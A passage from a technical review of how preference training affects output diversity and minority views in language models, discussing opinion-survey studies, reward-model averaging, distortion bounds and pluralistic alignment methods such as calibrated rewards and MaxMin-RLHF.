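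SFT is the most informative comparison because it also aims at the target distribution. It matched the training distributions more closely than the witness advantage did, and on familiar families with new parameters its excess distance was 0.09, compared with 0.16. But SFT lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval, whereas the GRPO run, which had a small KL penalty, left both almost unchanged. In this experiment, reinforcement learning therefore preserved benchmark performance better than SFT, though it did not always match the distribution more closely. Neither method fully matched the distributions of new families, where the witness advantage removed 36% of the error.

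The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. A variant that used only the sign of the witness advantage did as well as the full reward on most distribution families but failed on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. Its median distance there was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. Arabi and colleagues did not test rewards based on KL, which penalise the loss of rare outcomes more strongly and did better than squared distance in most of Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments.

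A second model, trained on draws from urns and on answers to opinion questions from different countries, came much closer to its targets. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new questions of these kinds and 61% to 72% on an unseen task about book preferences, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2 points. Most of these prompts gave the required percentages, so they tested the model's sampling rather than its knowledge of what people think. When the prompt gave only the context, such as the respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69% of the error.

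Both methods need a program to sort each answer into one of a limited number of outcomes and count them. This is easy when the answer is the result of a coin toss or the name of a programming language, but much harder when it is a page of advice that mixes several views.

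## Evidence on minority preferences

A view that only a minority of people hold can disappear at several points in training. The labellers may not include those people, or may never see an answer that expresses their view. The reward model may lose the view by averaging over labellers' preferences, and the policy may then amplify the majority's preference. Opinion surveys of finished models measure the combined effect of these steps.

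### Survey evidence

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They compared these probabilities with the poll answers of the whole US sample and of 60 demographic groups.

Most of the questions have options in a natural order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". The score for a question with *N* options is

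$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the whole population than any model was. Most models matched the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The table gives scores for five OpenAI models, first two base models and then three trained with human feedback.

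| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Liberal | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Telling a model which group to imitate usually improved the match a little but did not remove the differences between groups.

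These scores are weak evidence of lost diversity, because a model can score well by spreading its probability evenly. Suppose people's answers split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across four options. A model that answers at random scores 0.75, and so does a model that always gives the most common answer. This may explain why ada, one of the smallest models, had the highest score for every group in the table.

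The probabilities that models assign to answers are better evidence. text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, typically assigned more than 99% probability to one option, including when asked whether it approved of Joe Biden. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested open-ended answers from 21 newer models. They also surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's default answer.

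The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression sides. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some leaned towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

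The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. Each person's score is based on only about seven choices per dimension, so scores would vary considerably even if everyone chose at random. The main analysis also excludes every choice of Llama's default answer, which is the most direct evidence that someone is content with what models already write.

Counting individual answers avoids both problems. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. The survey tested finished models, so it does not show whether pretraining, SFT or preference training removed these answers.

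### Labellers and the answers they see

Every model that Santurkar and colleagues tested poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI's published figures for an earlier project show almost no labellers over 65. The groups that its feedback-trained models matched best also resembled those labellers, who were mostly young and college-educated. But base models, which are trained without labellers, also matched the poorly matched groups badly, so the choice of labellers cannot be the whole explanation.

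Even a representative group of labellers would not be enough if none of the answers they see expresses their view. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM. They had a judge model choose the answer that best expressed one set of values, such as traditional values, then trained Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO. If the method works, the trained model should express those values more clearly than the original model.

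When the candidate answers were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues then told one Llama model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Win rates rose to between about 70% and 90%. With the everyday requests from the survey, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

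In this experiment, the candidate answers mattered more than the choice between SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each run trained a model towards a single value, so the results show that a model can learn a less common preference, but not that it can keep several conflicting preferences in proportion.

Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, whereas HH-RLHF has one label per prompt. A single label cannot show whether people all agree or split 70% to 30%. With ten labels, a view held by 20% of people has an 89% chance of appearing at least once. The full sample is not representative, but a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

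### How a reward model averages disagreement

Most reward models are trained without information about who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to such pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

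Suppose a town can spend its surplus on roads, a library or a swimming pool. Sixty per cent of residents rank roads first, the library second and the pool third. The other 40% rank the library first, the pool second and roads third. So 40% of residents prefer the library to roads and 100% prefer it to the pool, an average of 70%. Roads average 60% and the pool 20%.

The reward model therefore gives the library the highest score, although 60% of residents would rather have roads. If the pool were left out of the comparisons, roads would come first. The optimal policy then amplifies the reward model's top choice. With a uniform reference model and a KL coefficient of 0.1, it recommends the library about 95% of the time. RLHF amplifies the majority's choice between two answers, but with three or more it can amplify an answer that the majority rejects in a direct comparison.

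Pooled comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value other content at 1 and grant information at 0, and the remaining 20% value other content at 0 and grant information at 10. Grant information has the higher average value, 2 against 0.8, but loses 80% of its comparisons with other content.

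Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. They point out that giving strong preferences little weight is sometimes safer, because otherwise people with the most extreme preferences could decide the result.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far such training can fall short of the best average value. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses answer 1 over answer 2 with probability σ(*s*(*u*₁ − *u*₂)). A larger *s* means users choose their preferred answer more reliably. (They call this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value its policy achieves.

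If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 5 when *s* is 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote between their answers. The worst case for RLHF is higher, and it grows exponentially with *s* when the policy must stay close to a reference model. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

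A version of their example with *s* = 10 shows how this happens. Almost all users value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. One user in 4,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly every comparison includes C, which beats both alternatives almost every time. But B wins about 30 of every 100,000 comparisons with C, because of the few users who value it, while A wins about 25, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference model almost never writes C, RLHF is left with A and B and favours B, although A's average value is 400 times as high.

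In this example, a tiny minority's preference wins over that of nearly everyone else, so errors from pooling comparisons do not always favour the majority. The example requires the compared responses to be very different from those the reference model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can perform this badly when the two match. Low distortion would not guarantee minority coverage, because the policy with the highest average value may give everyone the same answer.

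### Trials of preference matching and Soft Preference Learning

Xiao and colleagues tested preference matching, whose optimal policy reproduces the reward model's preferences instead of amplifying them. They generated two answers to each test prompt, calculated how the trained model split its probability between them, and measured the KL divergence of that split from the reward model's. Zero is a perfect match. The table gives their best results for preference matching (PM) at three settings, with average answer length in tokens.

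| Model | KL coefficient | Divergence, RLHF | Divergence, PM | Length, RLHF | Length, PM | Entropy, RLHF | Entropy, PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 | 254 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 110 | 229 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 89 | 241 | 1.84 | 1.57 |

The headline results, reductions of 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT in the first two rows, measure agreement with the reward model, not with people. If the reward model scores a minority's answer too low, a policy that matches it perfectly will give that answer too little probability.

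The match was also still poor. A model that always chose the answer to which the reward model gives a 21% preference would have a divergence of about 1.57.

Another problem with the OPT result is that Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by the KL coefficient, so at a coefficient of 0.1 the preferences to be matched were already amplified. The last row, which has no such scaling, is closer to the aim of preserving minority preferences, and the reduction there is 24%.

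Entropy fell in every row even though the match improved. The reported values are probably averages per token, because they are far too small to be totals for answers of this length. Total entropy may have risen, because the answers more than doubled in length. Either way, a model can move closer to a set of preferences while its choice of each token becomes less varied.

Slocum and colleagues tested political variety more directly by having models respond 32 times to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Soft Preference Learning with an α/β ratio of 2 produced more varied ratings than ordinary DPO. The ratings varied about as much as those for DPO at a temperature of 1.4, but the text was more coherent.

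The test did not compare the ratings with those of any population, and more variation can make a model less representative. If 90% of people strongly disagree with a statement and 10% strongly agree, their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9. A model that splits its responses equally between the two has a standard deviation of 1.5. Nonsense can also count as political variety. The judge rated one high-temperature DPO response as strong agreement, even though it had degenerated into fragments of code and foreign words.

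### Protecting the worst-off group or representing groups in proportion

Some researchers keep reward maximisation but change whose reward is maximised. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, trains the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In a small-scale test, the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text, and the trained model satisfied both. These preferences were easy to satisfy together because a sentence can be both positive and short.

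Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several weighted reward functions. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that favour the first equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other, a single reward that ranks the majority's answer first has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, while two opposing rewards with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have no error.

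Developers would train a separate policy on each reward, then choose a policy at random according to the weights. Each policy could amplify its own reward without changing the overall shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that an average error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε rewards, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add rewards one at a time and train each on the remaining error. In their experiments, these sets had lower error than the best possible single reward. This error measures how well the rewards match people's choices, but it doesn't measure what the policies write.

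The table compares the approaches in a town where 70% of residents want roads and 30% want a library. Each resident values their preferred option at 1 and the other at 0. In the last column, the town can also divide the money between the two, an option everyone values at 0.6. The RLHF row assumes a uniform reference model, and the other rows ignore the KL penalty.

| Method | Roads or library | With a compromise available |
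|---|---|---|
| RLHF, KL coefficient 0.1 | Roads 99.98% | Roads 99.7% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% each | Compromise 100% |
| Calibrated rewards, in proportion | Roads 70%, library 30% | Roads 70%, library 30% |

Protecting the worst-off group gives a small minority as much weight as a large one, and can lead to a single compromise answer that everyone accepts. Sampling answers in proportion to how many people rank each one first reflects the size of each group, but never produces the compromise, because it is nobody's first choice. A policy can therefore serve a minority without producing varied answers.

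Halpern and colleagues also show how to avoid extreme policies by removing rewards that disagree too often with the population. This can remove the reward of a consistent minority. If 10% of people disagree with the other 90% on every question, the majority's reward disagrees with a random person 10% of the time and the minority's reward 90% of the time. A rule that removes any reward with more than five times the lowest disagreement rate would remove the minority's reward, while increasing the squared error only from 0 to 0.01.

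### Real disagreement or error

The case for proportional representation assumes that labellers disagree because they want different things. If they disagree because some of them made mistakes, following the majority can be better.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF to Bai and colleagues, who created the dataset. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute 37% to Ouyang and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's InstructGPT, and 23% to Bai and colleagues. They describe one of these rates as disagreement between annotators and the other as disagreement between annotators and researchers. The 37% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how often HH-RLHF's raters disagree with one another.

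Even a reliable disagreement rate would not separate rater error from real differences in preference. Two raters who each recognise the better answer 75% of the time, with independent errors, disagree 37.5% of the time. So do two people drawn at random from a population with a stable split of 75% to 25%. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases, because only the error-prone raters would often contradict themselves. The explanations that annotators gave for their choices in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons offer another kind of evidence.

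At least some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF is systematic. Its creators asked raters for the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the more harmless one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. The answer itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. Pooling the labels made raters who had followed different instructions look inconsistent.

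Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if errors are equally large for all answers, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value. Following the majority is reasonable in that case. It is harder to defend for questions about religion or public spending, so a developer would need to decide which kind of disagreement a prompt involves before choosing a target.

### Proportional sampling or several views in one answer

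Sampling opinions in proportion to how many people hold them may be the wrong goal even when people really disagree. Santurkar and colleagues warn against optimising a model to match public opinion, because the model could reproduce racist views.

Proportional sampling also gives fewer people the answer they want. In the town with a 70% to 30% split, a model that always recommends roads gives 70% of users the answer they prefer. A model that samples in proportion does so for 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, on average. Sampling raises the share of library supporters who get their preferred answer from zero to only 30%, and no user sees both sides in one answer.

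A single answer that presents both views avoids this problem. Halpern and colleagues include this as one way to use their set of policies, in which the system collects an answer from each policy and either shows the answers together or combines them. They suggest it for advice and policy discussions, and proportional sampling for creative work. Someone must still decide which views to include and how much space each one gets. Such an answer would also score poorly on the usual diversity measures, an objection Lake and colleagues raise.

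In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people's average scores clustered around the balanced point. This does not show which kind of answer they prefer, because someone who chose traditional answers half the time and secular answers the other half would have the same average as someone who always chose the balanced one.

### Variety of text and variety of views

More varied text does not reliably restore missing views. Zhang and colleagues sampled their 21 models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and found no consistent increase in the range of values at higher temperatures. The range did widen when the models were explicitly asked to write four answers with diverse values.

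The trials that changed the training objective for chat and creative writing assessed diversity by counting distinct answers, measuring distances between embeddings or having a model judge it. None compared the trained model's answers with the opinions of a surveyed population, so it is unknown whether the methods that recovered the most variety, such as ReDiPO, also recovered minority views. Nobody has identified which positions disappeared in the large losses on PRISM, so it is also unknown whether they were minority views.

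The closest evidence comes from Arabi and colleagues, who trained a model on opinion survey questions from different countries. Their reward used the survey percentages as its target, and training brought the model's samples closer to those percentages even when the prompt did not state them. This result supports training on opinion data where it exists, but it does not show that a general incentive for variety would have the same effect.
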